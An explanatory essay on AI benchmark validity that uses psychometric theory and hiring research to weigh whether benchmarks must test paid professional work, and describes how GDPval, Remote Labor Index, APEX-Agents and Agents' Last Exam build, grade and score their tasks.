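# Must an AI benchmark test economically useful work to be valid?

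## What validity means for an AI benchmark

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks consist of exam questions, coding problems or puzzles. Work benchmarks use tasks taken from paid professional work or modeled on it. Some researchers and companies think testers should measure AI capability on this kind of work. Others reply that non-work prompts (test tasks nobody would pay for, such as a game or an absurd drawing request) can track progress just as well, because abilities in AI models tend to rise together. The disagreement is about validity, which in psychology and educational testing means how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score.

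Two tasks illustrate the disagreement. The first is preparing a price quotation for a buyer of medical equipment, the kind of task in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. The second is drawing a pelican riding a bicycle, which software developers use as an informal test of new models.

Suppose a model does well on both tasks. The quotation shows that the model can turn one buyer's request and one price list into a document that a grader accepts, and a firm might pay for that. It doesn't show whether the model could cope with a buyer who changes the order halfway through, or do the rest of a sales representative's work. The drawing has almost no value in itself, and its score means little until someone shows that models that draw better pelicans also do better at other things.

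### Validity belongs to the interpretation of a score

Psychologists have long had to measure properties that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. They call such a property a construct. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) worked out how to defend a claim that a test measures a construct. They thought it naive to ask whether a test is valid, writing that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." People may draw several kinds of inference from the same test, some sound and others not.

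Their example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing of a failed exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs that number and a description of the conditions. But anyone who claims the test measures proneness to anxiety is interpreting the correlation, and has to address other interpretations, such as that the test measures academic ambition. To rule that out, a researcher would check whether scores also rise with other people's ratings of how tense the student is, and whether they are unrelated to social class and career aims.

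Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity is a property of what scores mean, including the actions people take based on them, and not of the test itself. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, describes a continuing dispute with theorists who locate validity in the instrument. Messick's view suits AI benchmarks well because the people who build a benchmark, the people who run it and the people who quote the result are often different groups with different conclusions in mind.

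### Content, predictive and construct validity

Content validity is the degree to which the tasks in a test represent the whole domain that the test claims to cover. Testers establish it by defining the domain and sampling from it systematically. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that make hand arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses those questions covers problems with large, awkward numbers badly, and language models have struggled with such problems.

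Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts another result that played no part in producing it. The test's content need not matter in itself. Cronbach and Meehl observed that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) discuss an AI example, GPQA, which is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A model with a higher GPQA score may do better in a doctoral qualifying exam, but the paper that introduced GPQA did not test scores against later performance on any such exam.

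Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. But a model can fail a problem because it misreads the text or makes an arithmetic error, and it can succeed because the problem was in its training data. Bean and colleagues report that models did markedly worse on a fresh set of similar questions, which suggests that some GSM8K problems were in the training data. They still judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but they doubt claims that extend its results from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

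Messick divided these problems into two kinds. A test may be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct, or something irrelevant to the construct may raise or lower scores. One of his examples is a sight-reading exercise that uses a piece the musician already knows by heart. A similar problem occurs when benchmark questions leak into training data. Messick singled out "authentic" simulations of real tasks as vulnerable to the second problem, because their rich context comes with clues. If a tester gives a model exactly the three files it needs for a quotation, the model no longer has to work out which files matter.

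The constructs that people want to measure in AI are unsettled. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers showed how far they agreed with deliberately provocative statements by where they stood in the room. They had almost no consensus on what "reasoning" in an AI system is, or on whether models have it.

### From a measurement to a claim

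Salaudeen and colleagues apply these ideas to AI by starting from the claim and working back to the evidence. They first ask whether the claim is about a construct or a criterion, their term for something testers can measure directly. They then ask whether the benchmark measures that same thing and, if not, whether the inference from the measurement to the claim depends on a construct. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the benchmark measures.

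If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it is a fairly small step to infer that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. The two kinds of problem share techniques, and a tester can check the inference by giving the model the textbook questions. It is harder to justify inferring that the model has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert, because Olympiad problems give little information about common sense or adaptability, and no single further test would be enough to confirm or rule it out.

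The same analysis of GPQA shows that broader claims need more evidence. The claim that a model answers graduate-level multiple-choice science questions accurately requires only that the questions cover the fields well and that the result holds for other questions of the same type. A claim about answering scientific questions in general needs a demonstrated correlation with other science exams. A claim about general reasoning needs all of that, plus evidence that GPQA scores correlate with other measures of reasoning and do not simply reflect memorised facts. A benchmark can therefore be good evidence for a narrow claim even if it is poor evidence for a broader one, and Salaudeen and colleagues object to discarding it merely because the broader claim fails.

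Messick had treated every kind of validity as part of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues follow the testing theorists Lissitz and Samuelsen in keeping them separate, for a practical reason. If Olympiad scores reliably predict linear algebra scores, people may use them to make that prediction even if nobody can say what ability underlies both. A useless task such as the pelican may therefore serve as a measure without a theory of why it works, provided that the correlation is real.

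Validation can go only so far without constructs, because a general-purpose model has far too many possible uses for anyone to establish a separate correlation with each. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the premise that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics because that ability determines whether it can file taxes or price insurance. Cronbach and Meehl had made a similar point about counsellors, who must forecast behaviour in situations that no researcher has studied and so have to rely on fairly general constructs.

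### Samples and signs

Decades ago, personnel psychologists had to decide whether to select workers by testing them on the job's tasks or on abilities thought to matter for the job. According to Smith's *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (1991), Wernimont and Campbell argued in 1968 that employers relied too much on tests as "signs" of a disposition and too little on "samples" of the behaviour itself. A sample is a piece of the target behaviour, such as a gearbox repair for a prospective mechanic. A sign, such as an intelligence test, indicates an underlying ability that theory or experience links to the job.

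A sample has to resemble the job in its content and working conditions. A sign doesn't have to resemble the job, but it needs evidence of a link to it. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with the thermometer. A column of mercury does not look or feel hot, but people came to trust it because its expansion tracked the sensation of heat, different observers got the same readings, it made other regularities such as melting points more precise, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained it. By then it had replaced the human sense of temperature, which people had first used to check it. A defender of the pelican test can reasonably point to the thermometer, but would need similar evidence.

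Research on personnel selection does not clearly favour work samples over ability tests. Smith reports a 1984 analysis in which Hunter and Hunter pooled many earlier studies. When employers selected people on current job performance, work samples correlated with performance at 0.54 on average and a composite of ability tests at 0.53. For entry-level jobs with training after hiring, ability tests did somewhat better than a job tryout, at 0.53 against 0.44. Results vary widely between individual studies. Among maintenance mechanics in a food company, a work sample predicted supervisors' ratings and none of the paper-and-pencil tests did so significantly. Among sewing machine operators, three tests that copied parts of the job almost exactly had virtually no correlation with piece-rate earnings (−0.02, −0.06 and −0.08). Smith notes that earnings may have been a poor measure of performance, but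 the result shows that a test's resemblance to the job does not guarantee that it predicts performance.

A sample can also predict well for reasons that are unclear. Niessen, Meijer and Tendeiro (2018), in *Admission testing for higher education*, studied a Dutch psychology programme whose applicants read two chapters of a first-year textbook and took an exam on them. In the 2013 cohort, exam scores correlated at 0.49 with first-year grades. The researchers expected the scores to reflect cognitive ability, at least in part, but found no relationship between the two.

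A single work sample is weak evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 discussion of work-sample tests, cites a finding from education that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another, so a tester needs many tasks. Smith cites a warning from the reviewers Robertson and Kandola that when researchers check one work sample against another, a high correlation may show only that the two tests are alike. The same would apply to validating one work benchmark against another.

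These figures come from people, and the links they describe may not hold for AI models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a 2025 position paper, warns that a test may lose its predictive validity when a language model takes it, because the questions may relate to underlying traits differently than they do in humans. In Stanford HAI's example, a model may solve a complex differential equation but also insist that 2.11 is greater than 2.9. An employer who saw a job applicant solve the equation would not think to check whether the applicant could compare decimals. Evidence that a test predicts other performance by models has to come from the behaviour of models, and it may need renewing as developers change how they build them.

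Whether a task is a sample or a sign depends on the claim. The quotation task is a sample when a medical supplier wants to know whether a model can write quotations. It is a sign when a commentator cites it to show that AI in general is advancing, and that claim needs the same kind of evidence as one based on the pelican.

### Four claims that people rest on a score

People cite benchmark scores to support at least four claims: that a model can do a certain task, that models are improving in general, that a model can do a certain job, and that AI will change the economy.

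The claim about a task is the narrowest. To support it for quotations, a tester needs a varied set of requests that the model has not seen before and a scoring rule that checks what a buyer would care about. The scoring rule is easy to get wrong. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) audited the tests for all 25 public Integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. For 13 of the tasks, a submission could alter established content from the source data and still pass every test. One task requires the model to upload a file of user records to a storage service. Its six tests check, among other things, that the script runs and writes a non-empty file to the right place, but none compares the records with the originals, so a model could upload invented users and pass. Even a realistic task with a realistic output may therefore yield a score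 that does not support the claim that the model can do the task.

A benchmark supports the claim that models are improving in general if its scores move with scores on many different tests, across many models and over time, and if developers have not trained to the test, which would raise the score without an equal gain in the underlying ability. The benchmark does not have to resemble paid work. Cronbach and Meehl's rule for coaching applies directly here. A test remains a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, and is a poor one if only the test score rises.

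Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard of AI models to see whether its four economic benchmarks measure something separate from the other eight. The economic benchmarks did not form a statistical dimension of their own. However, several dimensions together predicted the economic scores better than a single general index did, at least with the best-fitting prediction methods. Zhu concludes that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should state which test of validity they used.

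A job is a bundle of tasks, so content validity is central again when the claim is that a model can do a job. Hua and colleagues point out that a benchmark may sample a small fraction of an occupation and still be named after the whole profession. Conditions also matter, because writing a grant review from a dossier that someone else has assembled is different work from first finding the evidence in an archive. A convincing case would cover the tasks that make up the job, perhaps drawn from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. It would also include an external criterion, meaning an outcome outside the tests, such as whether clients accept the work. The sewing machine operators are a reason to require an external criterion. Good quotations alone would be weak evidence that a model could replace a sales representative, and a good drawing of a pelican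 would be even weaker evidence.

The claim about the economy depends largely on facts that no benchmark measures. Firms have to adopt a model, pay for it, check its output and reorganize work around it, and customers have to want more of what it helps produce. Evidence for the claim would have to come from records of use, time saved and production. A score on professional tasks can be one input to a forecast, since a model that cannot do a task will not change how people do it.

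### How often benchmark builders offer evidence

Few benchmarks come with the evidence these claims would need. Bean and colleagues made the most systematic check so far. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model reduced them to 522, after the team had checked its output against human labels on a sample of 50. Then 29 expert reviewers read those 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each one, the reviewers recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, how its builders chose and scored the tasks, and what the builders concluded.

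Of the 445 articles, 53.4% presented some evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. That count is broad, since it includes articles that argued that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most articles could not tell whether one model's lead over another exceeded chance. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as harmlessness. The percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

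*The Benchmark Trap*, a 2026 critique of AI evaluation, concludes from the review that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading because they lack validity or evidence for it. The review's data don't support a conclusion that strong, because a benchmark published without evidence of validity may still measure what it was meant to, and later researchers can test whether it does. The review does justify caution about any broad claim that rests on a benchmark score alone.

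Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, with a checklist for each:

- Define the phenomenon, and measure any sub-skills separately.
- Control for unrelated demands, such as a strict answer format, that may affect the score.
- Sample tasks so that they represent the whole domain.
- When reusing an older dataset, report its limitations and compare results with the original.
- Test for contamination by training data, and hold some tasks back.
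- Report sample sizes and uncertainty when comparing models.
- Analyse the errors to see whether models fail for reasons that have to do with the construct.
- Justify the benchmark's validity, including its relevance to real applications.

None of these requires that a task have economic value, though following the last means connecting what a benchmark measures to some real-world use. That connection was often indirect. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% included tasks their builders had constructed for the purpose. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, so it does not cover GDPval or the other work benchmarks companies have published since.

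## The argument for testing AI on professional tasks

The groups that build work benchmarks tend to give similar reasons for doing so. No single source sets out the whole argument, but assembled from several it goes like this:

1. People consult benchmarks to learn what AI can do in the world.
2. Exam questions leave out much of what work requires.
3. Scores on exam-style benchmarks have risen faster than visible economic effects.
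4. So researchers should measure AI capability on tasks that professionals perform.

### What exam questions leave out

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announces GDPval, begins by noting the speculation about how AI will affect society. OpenAI thinks the clearest guide to those effects is what models can already do. It says academic tests and coding contests have pushed model reasoning forward but "often fall short" of the tasks many people handle in their everyday work.

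OpenAI presents GDPval as the latest step in a sequence that starts with MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in dozens of subjects. The sequence continues with SWE-Bench, where models fix software bugs, and SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming projects and the sums clients paid for them. GDPval extends testing on professional tasks to 44 occupations. Medical AI benchmarks have moved the same way. *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of healthcare and finance work, describes a shift from licensing-exam questions to conversations marked against physicians' rubrics, simulated clinical encounters and tasks inside an electronic health record.

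A model could answer medical licensing questions well and still be poor at working with patient records. A licensing question supplies the facts of a case, whereas a clinician using a record system has to find the facts, decide which of them matter and leave a note that colleagues can act on.

Work benchmarks leave things out too, as OpenAI acknowledges. GDPval gives the model one attempt, so it doesn't test whether the model can revise a legal brief after a client comments on it. A lawyer might also have to talk to the client before deciding to write a brief at all, whereas the GDPval prompt already specifies the document. GDPval is still closer to work than an exam is, mainly because the model has to handle reference files and produce a finished document.

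### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) make the boldest version of the argument in *Agents' Last Exam*. They point out that AI systems have beaten world champions at games and done well in olympiad mathematics and competitive programming, yet the effect on economic output, which they call "the metric that ultimately matters", has been "surprisingly muted". They attribute this largely to how AI is evaluated, and their remedy is a very large benchmark of professional tasks.

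The benchmark has 1,490 task instances in 55 fields of work. The fields are clusters of occupations that use similar software, based on O\*NET and the federal occupational classification, and they exclude sectors whose core work isn't digital. More than 250 specialists contributed. A contributor uploads a past project that took days or weeks and specifies the instructions, input files, software, expected output and scoring method. Reviewers grade the proposal much as they would a conference paper. Engineers turn accepted proposals into working tests and try them out, and a committee of experts checks that the reference answer is correct and the scoring is neither too strict nor too lax. When the paper appeared, 323 instances had not yet passed the committee's check. The team published about 150 instances and kept the rest private so that they would not leak into training data.

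The benchmark tests an agent, which is a model plus the software that lets it operate a computer. The agent works on a virtual machine and has no access to the reference answer. Scripts do most of the scoring, and in many tasks the output must meet a condition before its quality counts. In a machining task, for example, a tool path that causes a collision scores zero, however accurate the rest of it is.

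In the June 2026 paper, the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in its Codex software, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest tier and none of the 38 tasks in the hardest. No agent passed more than one of those 38, and the average pass rate on them was below 1%. Sun and colleagues describe this tier as the workflows on which most agents score zero, so the low pass rate probably reflects how they sorted the tasks as well as how far agents are from being able to do them.

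Scores have risen quickly since. On the original public tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%, according to *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark. Snorkel AI's current leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, uses a revised set of 122 public tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 45.9%, ahead of Kimi 3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. Part of the rise from 24.0% to 45.9% comes from the change of tasks, since Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score higher on the revised set. The 14-point rise on the original tasks is a better measure of progress, although those tasks have been public for months and developers could have trained on them.

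The rules for admitting tasks show how hard it is to keep a benchmark close to paid work. Sun and colleagues want tasks whose outputs a script can check. They give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of a bad task, because it has no objective criterion for success. They prefer asking for a reproduction of an existing game in a particular program, so that a script can compare the maps and characters with the original. But a client is much more likely to pay for a new game than for a copy, so the task that is easier to score is further from paid work.

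The results only partly support the claim that exams leave out much of what work requires. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, an established set of command-line tasks, but 23.3% on the tasks in Agents' Last Exam that an agent can attempt from the command line. The first score was therefore a poor predictor of the second. However, Terminal-Bench is a practical benchmark, not an exam, and Sun and colleagues describe their tasks as substantially harder and longer. Making a mathematics exam harder would also lower scores, so the drop does not show that economic content made the difference.

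Exams also cover many subjects. When Sun and colleagues used a language model to help map older benchmarks onto their 55 fields, MMLU had questions in 26 of them and GDPval had tasks in only 16. They criticize MMLU for testing what a model knows rather than what it can do. But when they classified the failures of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They concluded that the main bottleneck was knowledge of the field rather than skill in carrying out the steps. Some of this is practical knowledge, such as which software a specialist would use, that academic exams rarely ask about but a written exam could.

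### Why scores have outrun economic effects

An article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a mostly historical explanation for why AI benchmarks hadn't reflected economic impacts. In 2016, language models were so weak that people who worked on them tended not to think of them as doing economically useful tasks. They may therefore have deliberately chosen benchmarks that were cheap and fairly simple stand-ins for real work. Models then improved faster than researchers had expected, and the stand-ins went out of date.

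That is a good reason to doubt that a high score on an old benchmark reveals much about work, but it doesn't establish that poor benchmarks are the main cause of the gap between scores and economic effects. Firms need time to adopt a technology even when it works. OpenAI notes in its own announcement that the internet and smartphones took more than a decade to go from invention to widespread use. Economic effects would therefore trail scores for a while even if every benchmark consisted of professional tasks.

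GDPval scores allow a rough check of this argument. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reported that by February 2026 graders rated the best model's output at least as good as a professional's on 74% of GDPval tasks. Four months later, Sun and colleagues still described the economic impact as muted, so high scores on professional tasks had also come before any large economic effect. Four months is a short time for firms to change how they work, so this is weak evidence against GDPval. By the same reasoning, the gap between exam scores and economic effects is weaker evidence against exams than the argument assumes.

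The blog post *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) states as certain that models do worse on real work than on benchmarks, a gap it calls a "messiness tax", but conjectures that the tax may be constant. The length of task a model can handle at work would then be a fixed fraction of the length it can handle on a benchmark. If the fraction were one quarter, a model that managed eight-hour benchmark tasks would manage two-hour tasks in practice. Both figures would double together, with the practical one always two doublings behind. The benchmark would therefore overstate what AI can do today but measure the rate of progress correctly. The post notes that field experiments are still few and their results mixed.

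Sun and colleagues also argue that if agents eventually saturate benchmarks like theirs, this would show that AI can perform the underlying workflows well enough "for real industrial adoption". Brand and Burnham, who reviewed three work benchmarks including GDPval, are more cautious. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, they think high scores would mean that professionals delegate more and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI could take over their jobs. Much of this also applies to Agents' Last Exam. Its tasks are longer, but they still come with instructions, input files and a specified output, which someone at a firm has to work out first.

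### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The premises support a modest conclusion, here called the weak conclusion, that a claim about what AI can do at work needs evidence from work. A general measure of ability is not enough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 report in which Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that topped its general capabilities index. By that standard, it would have been wrong to infer from the index that those two models could do an Epoch employee's job.

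Such evidence does not always require a formal benchmark. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* suggests picking tasks people regularly do at work, judging how well AI does them and repeating the exercise as models improve. Its author tried this on his own job. According to Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*, he asked agents to replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, and to analyse a dataset and write a publishable article about it. A few tasks judged by one person are a small sample, but the tasks are real and he knows what the job demands.

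The weak conclusion also does not require every benchmark used for such a claim to contain work tasks. Researchers could use a puzzle to forecast whether clients accept a model's work, but they would need evidence from work, in the form of client data, to establish the link.

The argument doesn't support the strong conclusion that a benchmark without work tasks is invalid, because people also use benchmarks to support other claims. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) covers the more fundamental drivers of AI capabilities as well as economic impact. A developer can use arithmetic problems to learn whether a new training method improved a model's arithmetic. The argument's opening premise, that people consult benchmarks to learn what AI can do in the world, is true of many readers and many benchmarks, but the strong conclusion would follow only if it were true of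 all of them.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark from Google, is a clear counterexample to the view that a valid benchmark must test economically useful work. It contains 544 prompts that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Nobody would pay for the answer. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% on a stricter measure that required consistent success across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. This supports the claim that leading models still fail unpredictably at simple things. Legal briefs would be a worse test of that claim, because a model can write a bad brief for many reasons.

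The complaint about exams is also more about realism than pay. Exam questions are short, complete and easy to mark, and real work often isn't. But unpaid tasks can also be long and hard to mark. *RIP classic benchmarks* discusses evaluations in real settings where nobody can neatly specify success or grade it automatically, and it counts the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as an early example, although clients don't commission Olympiad proofs. Paid tasks can also be as short and tidy as exam questions.

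### If capability means economic usefulness

The strong conclusion becomes much more plausible if "capability" means economic usefulness. A benchmark without paid work would then contain nothing from the domain it claims to cover, so it would lack content validity. It might still predict usefulness, as ability tests did in the research on hiring, but its builders would have to show that it does.

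Sun and colleagues come close to this definition when they call economic output the metric that ultimately matters. Some definitions of artificial general intelligence also come close to it. But anyone who rejects the definition can hold that a test measures something worth knowing about a model even if no employer would pay for it.

Even some builders of work benchmarks object to choosing tasks by economic value alone. *JobBench* (2026) presents 130 tasks from 35 occupations, chosen both for their economic exposure to AI and because workers said they wanted to delegate the work. The paper argues that benchmarks based mainly on economic value tell "a replacement story", and it aims instead to encourage developers to build what workers want. This disagreement is about what AI should be for, so evidence about how well a benchmark measures economic value cannot settle it.

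At least one prominent index does not rely on a single definition. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists separate groups of tests for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The general group includes a version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

### Benchmarks as targets

Sun and colleagues have another argument for work benchmarks, which would hold even if exams were perfectly valid. Benchmarks influence what researchers work on. Once a field has a widely used test with checkable answers, they argue, progress there tends to speed up and deployment often follows. Their example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images that had this effect on computer vision. They say finance, law, electrical engineering and manufacturing lack comparable tests, so building some might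 lead developers to make models more useful in those fields.

A benchmark can become less informative when developers train models to do well on it. OpenAI reports that it gave an experimental version of GPT-5 further training to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. A tester would need professional tasks from outside GDPval to find out whether the model also became better at professional work in general.

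## How professional tasks are turned into a score

To turn professional work into a score that can be compared across models, a benchmark team chooses tasks, cuts whatever it cannot reproduce in a test, and decides which files and software the model gets and how to grade the result. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents differ in these choices, so a score of 40% means something different on each.

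### Where the tasks come from

OpenAI recruited professionals to write GDPval's tasks. Writers needed at least four years' experience in their occupation (the average was 14), and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each writer drew on their own work and submitted a request, any reference files and a finished deliverable. In the medical equipment quotation task, the model gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and must return an Excel file.

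At least three people reviewed each task. One reviewer, from the same occupation, checked that the task was typical of the work and that a colleague could complete it with the materials supplied. That check makes the test fair, but it also removes the part of the job where workers find out what is missing. OpenAI left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people.

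*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) starts from finished projects, most of them sold on a freelance market. The team hired 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The freelancers supplied the brief, input files and deliverable for each project. The team collected 550 projects this way, kept fewer than half, and added some from other sources to reach 240.

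The benchmark excluded work that involves dealing with the client, such as tutoring; work done in a team; and work whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimization. Evaluators had to be able to inspect the results in a web viewer, which ruled out back-end programming and tilted the selection towards design, video, audio and 3D models. One project involves using photographs to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

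*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks that investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers created for the benchmark, not tasks that anyone had commissioned as work. Brand and Burnham, who compared all three benchmarks in February 2026, report that the review process used language models to make the tasks harder, but they could not tell how much less like ordinary work the tasks became. A low score on APEX-Agents may therefore partly reflect a preference in the review process for tasks that models fail.

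### What the model receives

In GDPval, the model gets a long request and few files. The public requests average 337 words, according to *DAYJOB*, and 43% of the public tasks have no input file. The models did not all have the same tools in the original tests. OpenAI's models could search the web and run code, while the testers ran Claude through its ordinary website to use its file-creation features.

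A model attempting a Remote Labor Index project gets the brief, the input files and a list of file formats that evaluators can open. The rules do not require particular software for the agent, which matters a good deal for how scores have changed.

APEX-Agents comes closest to reproducing an office computer. It has 33 simulated workplaces, each with its own files and applications, many of them irrelevant to the task. In one task, the model must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data as European law defines it. The folders hold material on the breach and the law, but also files on an unrelated client and on privacy laws from outside Europe. The model has no web access. About 90% of the tasks require a written answer, and the rest require a file.

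The simulated workplaces also change over time. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) used a June 2026 version of APEX-Agents, before a July revision added connections to financial databases. The public leaderboard uses the latest version and the highest reasoning settings, so the paper warns against comparing its scores directly with the leaderboard's. Reports of APEX-Agents scores should therefore include the version.

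### Who grades the output

GDPval's graders work in the occupation the task comes from. They see the request and the reference files, and rank two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. In the original tests, each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Graders could sometimes guess the source of a deliverable because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

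Expert judgment of this kind is noisy. Two graders of the same output agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. OpenAI also asked other experts to review tasks GPT-5 had lost, and in 23% of their ratings they preferred GPT-5's version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", so a loss on GDPval is often usable work that was worse than the professional's.

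Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but found them insufficient, particularly for design, where a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. Three evaluators now judge whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, which makes it a win-or-tie rate. The grading scale has no clear place for work that a client would accept but that is somewhat worse than the freelancer's.

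The evaluators spent 11.4 minutes on average judging projects that had taken freelancers 29 hours, so they could easily miss a buried error. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every deliverable failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex.

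For APEX-Agents, a language model checks the output against a rubric of separate facts. Brand and Burnham think this is reasonable because the criteria are fairly objective. *Is Bash All You Need?* counts an output as passing only if it meets every criterion.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average human time | Usual output | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 (220 public) | 7 hours | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Experts compare the AI's output with a professional's |
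| Remote Labor Index | 240 (10 public) | 29 hours | Design, video, audio and 3D files | Three evaluators compare the AI's output with a freelancer's |
| APEX-Agents | 480 (all public) | 2 hours | Written answers | A language model applies a rubric |

The figures for how long these tasks take people are rough. Freelancers reported their own times for the Remote Labor Index, and professionals completed only some of the APEX-Agents tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) for GDPval's public tasks in their cost analysis, but an appendix table gives an average of 9.5 hours and a median of 5 hours.

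Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for models. On GDPval, win rates were highest for tasks under two hours and fell as tasks got longer. But *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

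### How to count a tie

GDPval graders can call a comparison a tie, and how ties are counted changes the gap between two models' scores. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best official result, winning 60% of its comparisons with professionals and tying 14%. GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. The gap between them is 10 percentage points if only wins count, but 3 points if ties count as well.

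The score is W + cT, where W is the percentage of wins, T is the percentage of ties and c is the credit for a tie. With full credit, GPT-5.2 Pro gets 60 + 14 = 74 and GPT-5.2 gets 50 + 21 = 71. With half credit, they get 60 + 7 = 67 and 50 + 10.5 = 60.5. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore leads by 3 points with full credit, 6.5 with half credit and 10 with no credit. A reader who sees only the full-credit scores would think the models were closer than the graders found them to be.

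Full credit for ties suits a buyer who wants to know how often the AI's output is at least as good as a professional's. Brand and Burnham prefer it because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's version. Half credit is better for judging whether the AI and professionals are equally good. Suppose graders compared two equally able professionals and called 20% of the comparisons ties. Each would win 40%, giving each a half-credit score of 50% but a win-or-tie rate of 60%. A model with a win-or-tie rate of 50% is therefore not quite as good as professionals, unless there are no ties.

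Sampling error also makes the scores uncertain. If each of the 220 public tasks supplied one independent result, a score of 74% would have a standard error of about 3 points, as large as the gap between the two models under full credit. Repeated grading and testing both models on the same tasks would reduce the uncertainty about the gap, but the size of that reduction can't be calculated from the two headline scores.

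The 74% was well above the 47.6% achieved by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original GDPval paper. Scores for newer models are available on GDPval-AA, a version that Artificial Analysis runs using the public tasks and its own software. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* had Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1890 and GPT-5.5 second with 1769. These are Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A model gains points when the judge, which is also a language model, prefers its output to another model's. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 121 points means the judge would prefer Opus 4.8's output to GPT-5.5's about two times in three. The judge compares AI outputs only with one another, so the ratings can't be converted into a rate of wins and ties against professionals.

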